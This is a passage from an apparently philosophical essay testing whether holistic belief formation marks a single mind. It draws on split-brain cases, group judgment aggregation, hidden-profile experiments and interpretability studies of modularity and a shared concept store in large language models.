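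Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in 1978. They showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His spoken answer took account of the claw and the pictures he saw his hands point to, but not the snow that had prompted the choice of the shovel.

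Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, reported results that do not fit this pattern. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. The patients could detect objects on either side of their visual field and indicate where they were with accuracy well above chance, whether they answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

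Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that the patients might have relied on other routes. Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and one hemisphere can give the other a hint through the body, which is called cross-cueing. In an experiment from the 1960s, a patient guessed aloud whether a light flashed on the left was red or green. After a wrong guess he would frown, shake his head and change his answer. The right hemisphere had received the colour and could hear the mistake, and the frown gave the speaking hemisphere a clue. Results from two patients tested years after surgery cannot settle how much of the classic pattern survives. Pinto and colleagues' conclusion also concerns consciousness, which the holism test leaves aside. Their finding about comparison is more relevant to the test than their finding about response.

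Operations that leave some fibres intact suggest that even a narrow connection between the hemispheres can partly integrate them. In 1981 John Sidtis and colleagues studied a patient, J.W., after surgeons had cut only the rear part of his corpus callosum. When they flashed the word "knight" in his left visual field, he could not read it out. He described two fighters in ancient uniforms and helmets, on horses, trying to knock each other off, and arrived at "knights". The remaining front fibres seemed to carry the word's meaning but not the word itself. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander et al., 2025) used brain imaging to compare patients after complete and partial operations. The complete operation greatly reduced the coordination of activity between the hemispheres, but a patient who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at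 the back had nearly normal coordination. This does not show that either hemisphere can use everything the other stores, but it makes it unlikely that unity declines in proportion to the fibres lost.

### Divided patients and the holism test

If one mind requires that any stored item could affect any belief, the patients in the classic experiments seem to fail this access condition, because the snow scene could not affect what P.S. said. At home, however, they move their eyes, hear themselves speak and use both hands together, so both hemispheres soon have the same information. A defender of the condition must decide whether these routes outside the brain count as access. If they do, two friends with telephones have access to each other's beliefs in the same sense. If they do not, someone who shops, works and talks normally has had two minds since the operation. Thomas Nagel considered such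 options in 1971 and concluded that there is no whole number of minds that these patients have.

A condition on use would count the patients as one mind, because outside the laboratory relevant information usually does affect what they do, and their families notice few conflicts. Egan's friend in the power cut, who also failed on one occasion, would count as one mind for the same reason. But this verdict depends on the patients' surroundings, since a patient who had to live with her eyes fixed on a dot would come to count as two minds without any change in her brain.

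Pinto and colleagues' patients fail the standard set by the evaluation reading even for two objects, since they could locate both but could not judge whether they were alike. Lewis fails it too, because he never judged his three beliefs together. But Lewis needed only to think about the street and the railway at the same time, while the patients could not make the comparison by thinking. This suggests a weaker condition that ordinary people meet, which is that a believer can bring any two of her beliefs together by reflection. Forgetting and poor cues make this hard in practice, but the condition excludes neither Lewis nor Jack. It does exclude a pair of friends, who have to speak to each other to bring their beliefs together.

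Answerability, by contrast, suggests that each split-brain patient is one person. Elizabeth Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), argues that such a patient has two minds but is one person, partly because neither half thinks of itself as separate from the other. P.S. fits her description. He treated his left hand's choice of a shovel as his own and gave a reason for it, although the reason was false. He could have said that he had no idea why his hand had chosen it, or treated the choice as somebody else's.

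## Groups whose beliefs are formed holistically

Lewis's two maps of Princeton and the split-brain patients cast doubt on the claim that a single mind must form its beliefs holistically. The converse claim is that any system that forms its beliefs holistically is a single mind. If that is true, a group of people that forms its beliefs this way is a single mind.

### Science as a believer

Fodor modeled holistic belief fixation on science, but as Pinker objected, science is the work of a community. This raises a separate problem for the holism test. If science is isotropic and Quinean, then either the scientific community is a single mind or holism is not enough to make a single mind.

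Calling the scientific community a mind has some merit. Its journals and databases hold far more than any member knows, and a discovery in one field can change what people accept in another. When physicists discovered that fusion powers the sun, they removed Kelvin's objection to slow evolution, and biologists benefited without needing to understand fusion. People also say that science now accepts a theory, much as they say that a neighbour does.

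However, to count as a mind under the test, a group must also act on its beliefs, and the world's scientists do not act together on theirs. Separate laboratories, universities and space agencies decide what to do, often in competition with one another. It is also unclear what the scientific community believed about the age of the sun while Kelvin and Darwin disagreed. If the community was a single believer, it seems to have held contradictory beliefs, or perhaps no belief about it, although neither man contradicted himself.

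A defender of the test could instead deny that science is holistic in practice. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two sets of published medical findings that nobody had connected. Some researchers had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others had found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and white, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Anyone who read both literatures could infer that fish oil might help these patients, but the two groups hardly cited each other. The use reading of the test requires relevant facts actually to affect beliefs, so on that reading science fails the test and need not count as one mind.

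This saves the test only as long as scientists miss such connections. If a search program found every one of them and alerted the right researchers, the use reading would imply that the world's scientists had merged into one believer. They would be much better informed, but they could still disagree and compete for the same grant.

### Three judges and a contract

To decide whether a group is a believer, one has to know what it believes. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager used the example of courts with several judges to show a problem with the obvious proposal that a group believes whatever most of its members believe. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) developed this example into a general result.

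Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. Most of the judges accept that there was a contract and most accept that there was a breach, yet most reject liability, which follows from the two. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them. List and Pettit call the choice between these procedures the discursive dilemma.

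The conflict is even sharper in another of their examples, in which three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and everyone can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Each claim therefore wins by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

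The problem can also develop slowly. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the majority votes no, the party can't carry out all three policies without borrowing. A different majority may have supported each policy, for good reasons.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit asked whether some other voting rule could avoid the dilemma. They looked for a rule that turns the members' judgements on a set of connected propositions into judgements for the group. The group's judgements had to be complete, so that it accepts either each proposition or its negation. They had to be consistent, and they had to include everything that logically follows from them. List and Pettit then imposed three conditions on the rule:

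- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every combination of views that rational members might hold.
- **Anonymity:** it gives every member the same weight, so swapping two members' views makes no difference.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no rule satisfying all three conditions always gives the group complete, consistent and logically closed judgements. The judges' case contains the core of the proof. Anonymity means that only the number of supporters can matter, and systematicity means that the same number must have the same effect on every proposition. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "it is not the case that there was both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none of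 them.

If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and therefore that there was a contract, which it did not accept. List and Pettit extend the argument to larger odd-sized groups by adding members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both. For even-sized groups, they use a case in which half the members accept that both premises hold and half reject this, so the rule must accept both positions or neither.

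The result covers any rule of this kind, including those that require a two-thirds majority. It assumes that every member is perfectly rational. The incoherence comes from how the group combines its members' views, so choosing more logical judges would not remove it.

### How groups get round it

A group has to give up one of the requirements. Its members might discuss the issues until their views fit a pattern that doesn't make the majority's views inconsistent. List showed that majority voting produces consistent views if each member's views are consistent and an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. The person in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority's views are as consistent as hers.

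Another option is to let one person decide. The group's judgements will then be as coherent as that person's, but only because they are the same judgements.

The group could also accept a proposition only when an unusually large majority supports it. List and Pettit report that with three propositions to settle, more than two thirds of the members must support each one. In a group of 100, that means at least 67, so at most 33 people reject any given proposition and at most 99 reject one or more. At least one member accepts all three, and since her views are consistent, so is the group's list. But the group may have no view on many questions. With only three judges, the court would need unanimity, and in the contract case it would decide nothing.

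The court's second procedure violates systematicity. It counts the judges' votes on the contract and the breach but ignores their votes on liability. List and Pettit call this the priority strategy, because the group settles some propositions before others. The group's view on one proposition can then depend on its views on others.

Because of this dependence, the court can change its verdict even if no judge changes their mind about liability. Suppose Judge 1 decides that there was no valid contract after all. He already thought the defendant was not liable, so the judges still oppose liability by two to one. But only Judge 3 now accepts that there was a contract, so the court switches from finding the defendant liable to finding him not liable. In the same way, Beth's memory of the ferry changed her view of the fox.

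This is a limited formal counterpart of the Quinean property. The court's rule only goes from premises to conclusion, whereas a Quinean thinker who found the conclusion incredible might reconsider a premise. List and Pettit allow for groups that do this, and the party with three incompatible policies might well drop its tax cut. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions should come first. The rule also has no measure of simplicity and covers only the propositions on the court's list.

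This kind of holism does not need much of a mind either. The three judges could sit in separate rooms and send their votes to a clerk, who applies the rule without thinking about the case. The court's verdict would still depend on its other findings, although no one had weighed them together. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, makes a related point in *Hierarchical Agency*, a published conversation with an AI model. He wants a theory in which the whole and its parts are both agents, and he considers it inadequate for agents to vote and produce only a "contract".

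### Whether the group is an agent

The employees' case gives the best reason to take group beliefs seriously. If the company follows its members' reasons, it will approve a pay sacrifice that they all oppose. So "The company thinks the guard is worth the money" cannot be shorthand for what most of the employees think. Davis (2020), in *Extended Minds, Collective Minds, and Group Agents*, considers such results the most powerful objection to the view that group attitudes are only individuals' attitudes.

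However, the sacrifice still follows from the employees' individual votes and the rule they agreed on. Someone who knew the votes and the rule could predict the decision without supposing that there was a fourth believer. The theorem rules out calculating the group's view on each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone, but it leaves open explaining the group's views by everything its members think, together with how they have organised themselves. Michael Bratman holds a similar view of group intentions, which he takes to consist of related attitudes in individual minds.

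List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) defends the reality of group agents, and List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a short argument for it. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, and some theorists of international relations treat states the same way. If we cannot explain an organisation's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really is an agent, just as physicists have a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields.

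List requires an agent to have states that represent how things are, states that represent its goals, and a capacity to act on both. He excludes pedestrians who happen to be on the same street. He also excludes workers on strike and villagers who build something together, because the individuals remain the agents even though they cooperate. But a firm with deep internal disagreements can still qualify if its overall behaviour makes sense only as that of one agent.

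These conditions make agency a separate matter from holistic belief formation. The scientific community may form its beliefs more holistically than a firm does, but it has no obvious goals that it pursues as a body, so it resembles the cooperating villagers. A firm could meet List's conditions even if its sales department never learns what its engineers know. List also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, since both involve goal-directed agents other than individual human beings. If so, what holds for firms should also hold for machines, and holistic belief formation would be neither necessary nor sufficient for being one agent.

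The philosopher Robert Rupert is more sceptical. In *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), he asks when a group of minds forms a single cognitive unit. He accepts that group minds might turn out to be indispensable to explanation, but he doubts it and sets out difficulties that their defenders would have to overcome. Szanto, who defends the idea of a group mind, agrees with him that we cannot reasonably speak of a group's beliefs unless we are prepared to say that it has a mind.

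That makes List and Pettit's conclusion harder to accept. If the court has a belief about the contract, there must be a mind that has it, and it is fair to ask what that mind does that the judges' minds do not. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* adds another requirement, that a group's cognitive processes must involve states with original intentionality. Such states are about things in their own right, not because someone interprets them that way. A written verdict would not qualify, since it is about a contract only because of the people who write and read it.

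We can treat the court as a unit without settling that question. On Rovane's approach, what matters is whether the court is committed to overall rational unity. If its published ruling contradicts itself, a lawyer can hold the inconsistency against the court even though each judge was consistent. List and Pettit say that groups try to reason from general principles partly because they have to answer to members and outsiders in this way. The scientific community issues no such ruling, and nobody accuses it of contradicting itself when two laboratories publish incompatible results.

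### From modules to group minds

Bryce Huebner argues for group minds from the opposite direction. He had already defended the idea in his dissertation, *Distributing Cognition* (2008), where he acknowledged that most philosophers and cognitive scientists do not take talk of group mental states literally. His book *Macrocognition* (2014) starts with the individual. According to Tollefsen's review, Huebner regards a person's mind as a network of modules that evolution put together haphazardly. Each module processes a narrow range of information, and the person's behaviour results from the way the modules' outputs combine. If that is all it takes for an individual to have a mind, a group organised in the same way has one too.

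He begins by ruling out three kinds of case:

- The organisation merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, who use everyone else as tools.
- The behaviour results from simple rules that individuals follow, as when termites build a nest.
- The members already have the kind of state that we want to ascribe to the group, and the group's processing is no more sophisticated than theirs.

His example of the last kind is the stock market's response to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Traders quickly sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch the shuttle. Three of the share prices steadied during the day, but Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The journalist James Surowiecki wrote that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner thinks the individual traders' judgements explain the fall, so there is no need to attribute a judgement to the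 market.

The same principle excludes the court. The judges have beliefs about contracts, and combining them takes only counting and one step of logic. Tollefsen notes that Huebner's principle also rules out other accounts that build group beliefs out of members' beliefs, including List and Pettit's. Huebner objects that if the members' states cause all the effects, the group's state causes none.

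For the remaining cases he sets three positive conditions. First, the group must contain many subsystems, each dedicated to a particular task. Second, individuals or teams, with their equipment, must carry out these tasks and combine their results through local connections. Third, each connection must depend on a "trading-language", a limited shared code that lets one team use another's results without knowing how the other team produced them. In a particle physics experiment, for example, the people who analyse collisions might receive a table of particle tracks without understanding the electronics that recorded them.

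Huebner tentatively suggests that large groups in high-energy physics come close to having minds in a full sense. Their members pass partial results along until the group has a representation that adjusts what it does next, and they have procedures for catching errors. He thinks few real groups meet his conditions and that minds come in degrees. A honeybee colony has a minimal mind, with states that tie information directly to action but nothing like human belief. He also doubts that a huge collaboration knows what it publishes. Perhaps no member understands the whole project, and he thinks it is hard to call a claim knowledge if nobody can locate its justification or take responsibility for it. Tollefsen replies that a group might know something because its methods are reliable, even if no one can state the full justification.

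Huebner's condition about trading languages conflicts with the holism test because it requires the subsystems to be largely encapsulated. His best candidates for group minds are federations whose specialists work separately and pass on only results. If he is right, a system can be one mind without forming its beliefs holistically. But the argument depends on his view that an individual mind also consists of largely encapsulated subsystems. Fodor would say that a person has central systems as well, and that the physics collaboration resembles her perception much more than her thinking.

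The scientific community doesn't fit Huebner's account well either. Many scientists could follow the whole dispute about the sun's age, so their individual reasoning may explain its outcome. A single large experiment is a better candidate, even though its members deal with a much narrower range of subjects. So the most holistic group may not be the one most like a mind.

### Hidden profiles

Psychologists can test whether a group uses what its members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a design now known as the hidden profile in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Each member gets a share of the facts that favours the wrong option, while all the facts together favour the right one.

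Suppose three people must choose between two job applicants, one with six strengths and the other with four. All three know the weaker applicant's four strengths, but each knows only two of the stronger applicant's six, and no two people know the same ones. Each sees four strengths against two and prefers the weaker applicant. If they pool what they know, they will see six against four. Ana's four components were in this position, since none of them alone had a reason to recommend a refill.

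Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for president of the student body, one of whom they had designed to be the best. In some groups, every member had all the information on paper. Other groups had the same information in total, but the best candidate's advantages were divided among the members.

| Members' information | Individuals who preferred the best candidate before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
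|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 67% | 83% |
| Facts scattered, most members drawn to the same rival | 25% | 24% |
| Facts scattered, members divided between two rivals | 21% | 12% |

Discussion helped when all members already had the facts, but it did not correct the error when the facts were divided among them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies, with 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile, where some of the facts needed to find the best answer are known to only one member each, were about eight times less likely to find that answer than groups whose members had full information. The hidden-profile groups mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of those only one member knew. They tended to decide better when they mentioned more of the unshared facts.

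Part of the explanation is probability. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. A fact they all know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^4), since all four would have to leave it out.

The design fits the use reading closely. Access is not the obstacle, because members can talk to one another and mention any fact they know. Lu and colleagues found that it made no difference whether groups met in person or communicated in some other way. The results from groups with full information show that the facts are sufficient and that people can weigh them. A group that used everything its members knew would do equally well however the experimenter distributed the facts, so the gap between the two conditions measures how far real groups fall short of this. Researchers can calculate the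 gap from the decisions alone, so they have been able to set similar tasks for teams of AI agents.

However, the gap may exaggerate the failure to share. In 2003 Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave individuals the facts that one group member would have, and later the complete set. Many kept their first preference because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important or more credible. Some groups may therefore hear the decisive facts and discount them. Such groups still fail to use the facts, but the failure happens in each member's mind, and more sharing would not remove it.

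A person who has learned the facts in a misleading order can thus fail in much the same way as a group. Some groups also use what they know better than some individuals do. When Stasser and Titus gave everyone all the facts, the groups chose the best candidate more often than their members had alone. If the use reading's standard is low enough for an ordinary person to count as one mind, some of these groups will probably count too, although each consisted of four students who had met to discuss an imaginary election.

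## Experiments on single AI models

The four students in a hidden-profile experiment each bring their own memories to the meeting. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a single network, so it looks like a better candidate for a single holistic believer. Researchers can also copy a model, change one fact in one copy, and compare the two copies' outputs, which nobody could do with students. The same method distinguished Ana's integrated reasoner from her cautious medicine component.

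A model can hold a fact in two places, its weights and its context. Its weights are the billions of numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. Its context is the text it is currently processing, such as a question and any attached documents. If a language model had to explain Beth's dead hens, the ferry crew's remark might be in the weights, because the training text included it, or in the context, because Beth had pasted in last winter's diary. A model might use a fact well from one place and badly from the other, so we need separate evidence for each.

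The network handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each of the network's dozens of layers reads the stream and adds something to it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes a rough division of labour that many researchers accept, in which attention steps pass information between tokens and blocks of artificial neurons bring in new information. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes from the stream. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

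### Different neurons for different kinds of task

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models develop the specialisation that brain scans reveal in people. They ran six openly available models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning.

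Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs the verb "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". In one of the social tasks, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to complete a sentence about how he feels.

The most direct way to find the neurons that matter would be to take each one in turn, give it the value it had for the other problem in the pair, and see how far the answer moved. With more than a million neurons in each model, that would take more than a million runs for every pair. Han and colleagues used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together:

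1. Run the model on both problems and record the value of every neuron.
2. Subtract each neuron's value on the second problem from its value on the first.
3. Calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in that neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers.
4. Multiply the difference by the gradient to get the neuron's score.

Some invented numbers for the verb task show why both factors matter.

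| Neuron | Value for "keys" | Value for "key" | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A both responds to the difference between singular and plural and affects the verb. Neuron B only responds to the difference, and neuron C only affects the verb.

For each task, the researchers listed the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for two tasks of different kinds. With 2,000 neurons on each list, two tasks of the same kind would share about 460 neurons, and two tasks of different kinds about 120. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap,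 without information about their subjects, came close to recovering the four kinds.

Next, to test whether the neurons really had these effects, they took the neurons that mattered most for one task and, while the model did a different task, set them to the values that belonged to the opposite answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average if the two tasks were of the same kind and by 2.5 points if they were not.

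| Neurons that matter for | Loss on other tasks of that kind (points) | Loss on tasks of other kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The social result is the weakest, since the gap between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant. The large losses also come partly from the method, which feeds the neurons misleading values instead of switching them off. When the researchers set the neurons to zero in one model, the loss fell from 32.9 to 6.2 points within formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 points within social reasoning. Neurons still mattered more for their own kind of task, but by much smaller amounts.

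Tasks of the same kind tend to share vocabulary, so the pattern might have come from the wording of the questions rather than the reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million weights. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both problems right, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on the language tasks but between 3 and 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, mostly because it tended to give the same answer to both problems in a pair. The procedure separated language from everything else in GPT-2 but did not clearly separate the kinds of reasoning. The pattern in the large models therefore seems to depend on their ability to solve the problems.

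GPT-2 also has a poorer grasp of what words mean, so the GPT-2 result alone cannot rule out an effect of wording. In a second, more direct check, the researchers grouped the tasks by how similar their sentences were, using several standard measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four kinds, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while the grouping by neurons scored 0.78.

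Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require working out who had a motive and whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons did both jobs, the two calculations could corrupt each other, and training that improved one might damage the other. The brain's need to save energy cannot explain specialisation in a model, because a model uses no less energy when fewer of its neurons are active.

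The result also affects Cosmides and Tooby's argument from evolution. These models started without specialised neurons and acquired them through one general learning procedure applied to one task, predicting the next token. Specialisation in an adult brain is therefore weak evidence that evolution supplied the specialised parts, although evolution may have done so.

### What the specialisation leaves open

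The 3 per cent overlap between tasks of different kinds is small, but it is about sixty times the 0.05 per cent or so expected from two random lists of this size. The separation between kinds also weakens as the lists grow. With the top 5 per cent of neurons for each task, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within a kind and 10.2 per cent across kinds. The few most influential neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while the many less influential ones are much less so.

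In an earlier search for human-like divisions, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain imaging that looks for units that respond more strongly to one type of material than to a comparison. They found language-selective neurons that the models needed for language tasks, but according to Han and colleagues the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. This may be because a neuron can respond strongly to stories about people without affecting the model's answer. Attribution patching leaves such neurons out.

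Han and colleagues did not test encapsulation. Most of their problems are a sentence or two long, and each was meant to need one kind of reasoning. A model that used its neurons for physical reasoning whenever they were relevant would therefore still do well on the social tasks without them. A better test would use cases like the woman on the frozen lake. If interfering with the neurons for physical reasoning changed the model's answer about her mood, the social answer would depend on physical information. The study also examined only neurons at the last token before the answer and left out the attention steps, where much of the exchange between parts of a text takes place.

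Nor do the experiments rule out Samuels's library model, because the specialised neurons might hold knowledge that the rest of the network reasons with.

### Experts that share one stream

Some models have divisions that engineers put there on purpose. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several separate blocks of neurons, called experts, in place of a single block. The name suggests a panel of specialists, each with its own opinion, but the calculation works differently:

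1. A token's residual stream, which already includes information from earlier tokens, arrives at the layer.
2. A small network called the router gives each expert a score for that token and picks the highest few, perhaps two out of sixty-four.
3. Each chosen expert reads the stream and calculates something to add to it.
4. The layer combines these additions, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and writes the result back into the same stream.
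5. In the next layer, attention again moves information between tokens, and a different router chooses among a different set of experts.

The main purpose is efficiency, since the model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. None of the six models Han and colleagues studied has this design, so the specialisation they found did not come from routers.

An expert has private weights, much as Fodor's parser has a private grammar, but it doesn't form a separate view that could be maintained against those of other experts. It receives information that other experts have already added, and later layers read the combined result with no record of which expert added what. It also has no private memory that carries over from one token to the next. If Ana's four components were experts in such a model, the one with information about medicine could read "Ana still away on Thursday night"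 in the stream as soon as an earlier layer had computed it.

This design comes closer to Carruthers's wide-scope encapsulation than to a federation. Any expert might contribute to any token, but only a few do each time. The router has to choose experts before they have done their calculations, so it may leave out a relevant one, and a later layer may not correct the omission. This is a small version of the frame problem, which engineers deal with by training the router rather than by writing rules for it.

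### Concepts that many processes can use

If specialised parts of a model exchange information through the stream, some of that information should be usable for many purposes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. They drew on global workspace theory, which Shanahan and Baars applied to the frame problem. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the idea by contrasting unnoticed adjustments of posture with a deliberate plan about where to shop.

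Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to the residual stream would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token at that point or later. They could then read the stream in the middle of a calculation as a short list of words.

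Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced only the component of the stream for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". The model had apparently used one stored fact, that spiders spin webs, to reach another, that they have eight legs, and changing the result of the first step changed the result of the second.

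In 50 prompts that required an unstated middle step, swapping that step inside the model for a random alternative of the same type produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap also took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the answer did, so it is unlikely that the component for "ant", for example, simply contained the answer "6".

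The experiment that bears most directly on access tested whether several operations could use the same concept. Replacing "France" with "China" in the stream changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the ones that fit China. Across similar swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the model gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. In most of the failures, the original concept had barely registered on the lens before the swap. A single representation can thus feed several operations, but not reliably for every type of concept.

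These representations make up less than a tenth of the variation in the stream but have a disproportionate effect. In 90 two-step problems, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the middle step into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed the answer in 28 per cent. That fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from affecting the first part.

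### Two answers from one model

Some uses of a fact bypass this shared store. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part of the stream that the lens picks out. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones.

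The model therefore had information about the language in at least two forms, and changing one did not correct the other. This resembles the split in the self-described careful driver who slows down nervously at one junction. However, an artificial intervention created the conflict, and the experiment does not show how often the two forms disagree in ordinary use.

Removing the strongest of these representations had similarly uneven effects. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, find an answer in a passage, and answer multiple-choice questions on factual subjects. But its score on two-step questions fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the representations across the widest range of layers. It also did much worse at writing sonnets and completing analogies. It kept more of its ability at school mathematics when it could write out its working, presumably because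 the intermediate results were then in the context and it did not have to hold them in the stream.

### Criticism of the workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules in Claude for a workspace to connect, and they do not know what determines which representations enter the shared store. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, but in other models and with a different method, and nobody has shown that these neurons are encapsulated.

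Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory for the human brain, welcomed the result in invited comments. But in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point to several differences from the human brain. For instance, the lens finds about 25 active words at a time, while people can hold three or four items in working memory, although many of the words are facets of a single idea. They also propose dividing a model in two to see whether it could host two such stores that occasionally disagree, as the hemispheres of a split-brain patient do. That experiment would test the unity of a model much more directly than any so far.

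In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long ask whether there is a single store. They distinguish a set of representations that the model can report and reason with from a unified stream. In a stream, the representations also influence one another and reach the rest of the network by shared mechanisms. In a mere set, concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for fiction might both be reportable but interact little. They find the evidence strong for a set, and suggestive but incomplete for a stream. They add that reasoning in steps shows that earlier contents affect later ones, but not that the influence is holistic.

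Their doubt matters for the holism test, because a set without a stream could amount to several specialized systems that happen to be good at reporting. The lens might also make the store look more unified than it is. It selects representations by their influence on later words, so their influence is not very surprising. And because it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, it may miss much of what the model uses. In the commentaries, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an openly available model, which is useful because outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's weights.

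### Facts in the context

A language model has better access to the facts in its context than a person has to the facts in a conversation. Human working memory loses most of its contents within seconds, but attention lets the model retrieve anything its earlier layers calculated about any earlier token. If somebody types in Ana's four facts, each can affect every later word.

A model does not always use the information it has access to, and what it draws from its context depends on the question. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke lines at about the right place, and the lens found no numbers. When they asked how many characters a line had, number words appeared on the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed an answer of "46" to "65". The model had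 some measure of line length in both cases, but made it available for other purposes only when the question required it.

That is a sensible way to avoid checking everything, and it resembles how a reminder helps people use a fact they already know. It can also fail in the way people do. A model that read Beth's diary before anyone mentioned hens would have had no reason to mark the ferry crew's remark as important, and would have to find it again when the question came. Attention makes this possible for text still in the context, but facts stored in the weights have no tokens to attend to.

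### Facts in the weights

Early experiments suggested that facts stored in a model's weights had little effect on one another. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but when given the mother's name and asked for her son, it was correct only 33 per cent of the time. Jack likewise had only one-way access to what he knew about Beatrice Ogden. Models could reverse a statement if it was in their context.

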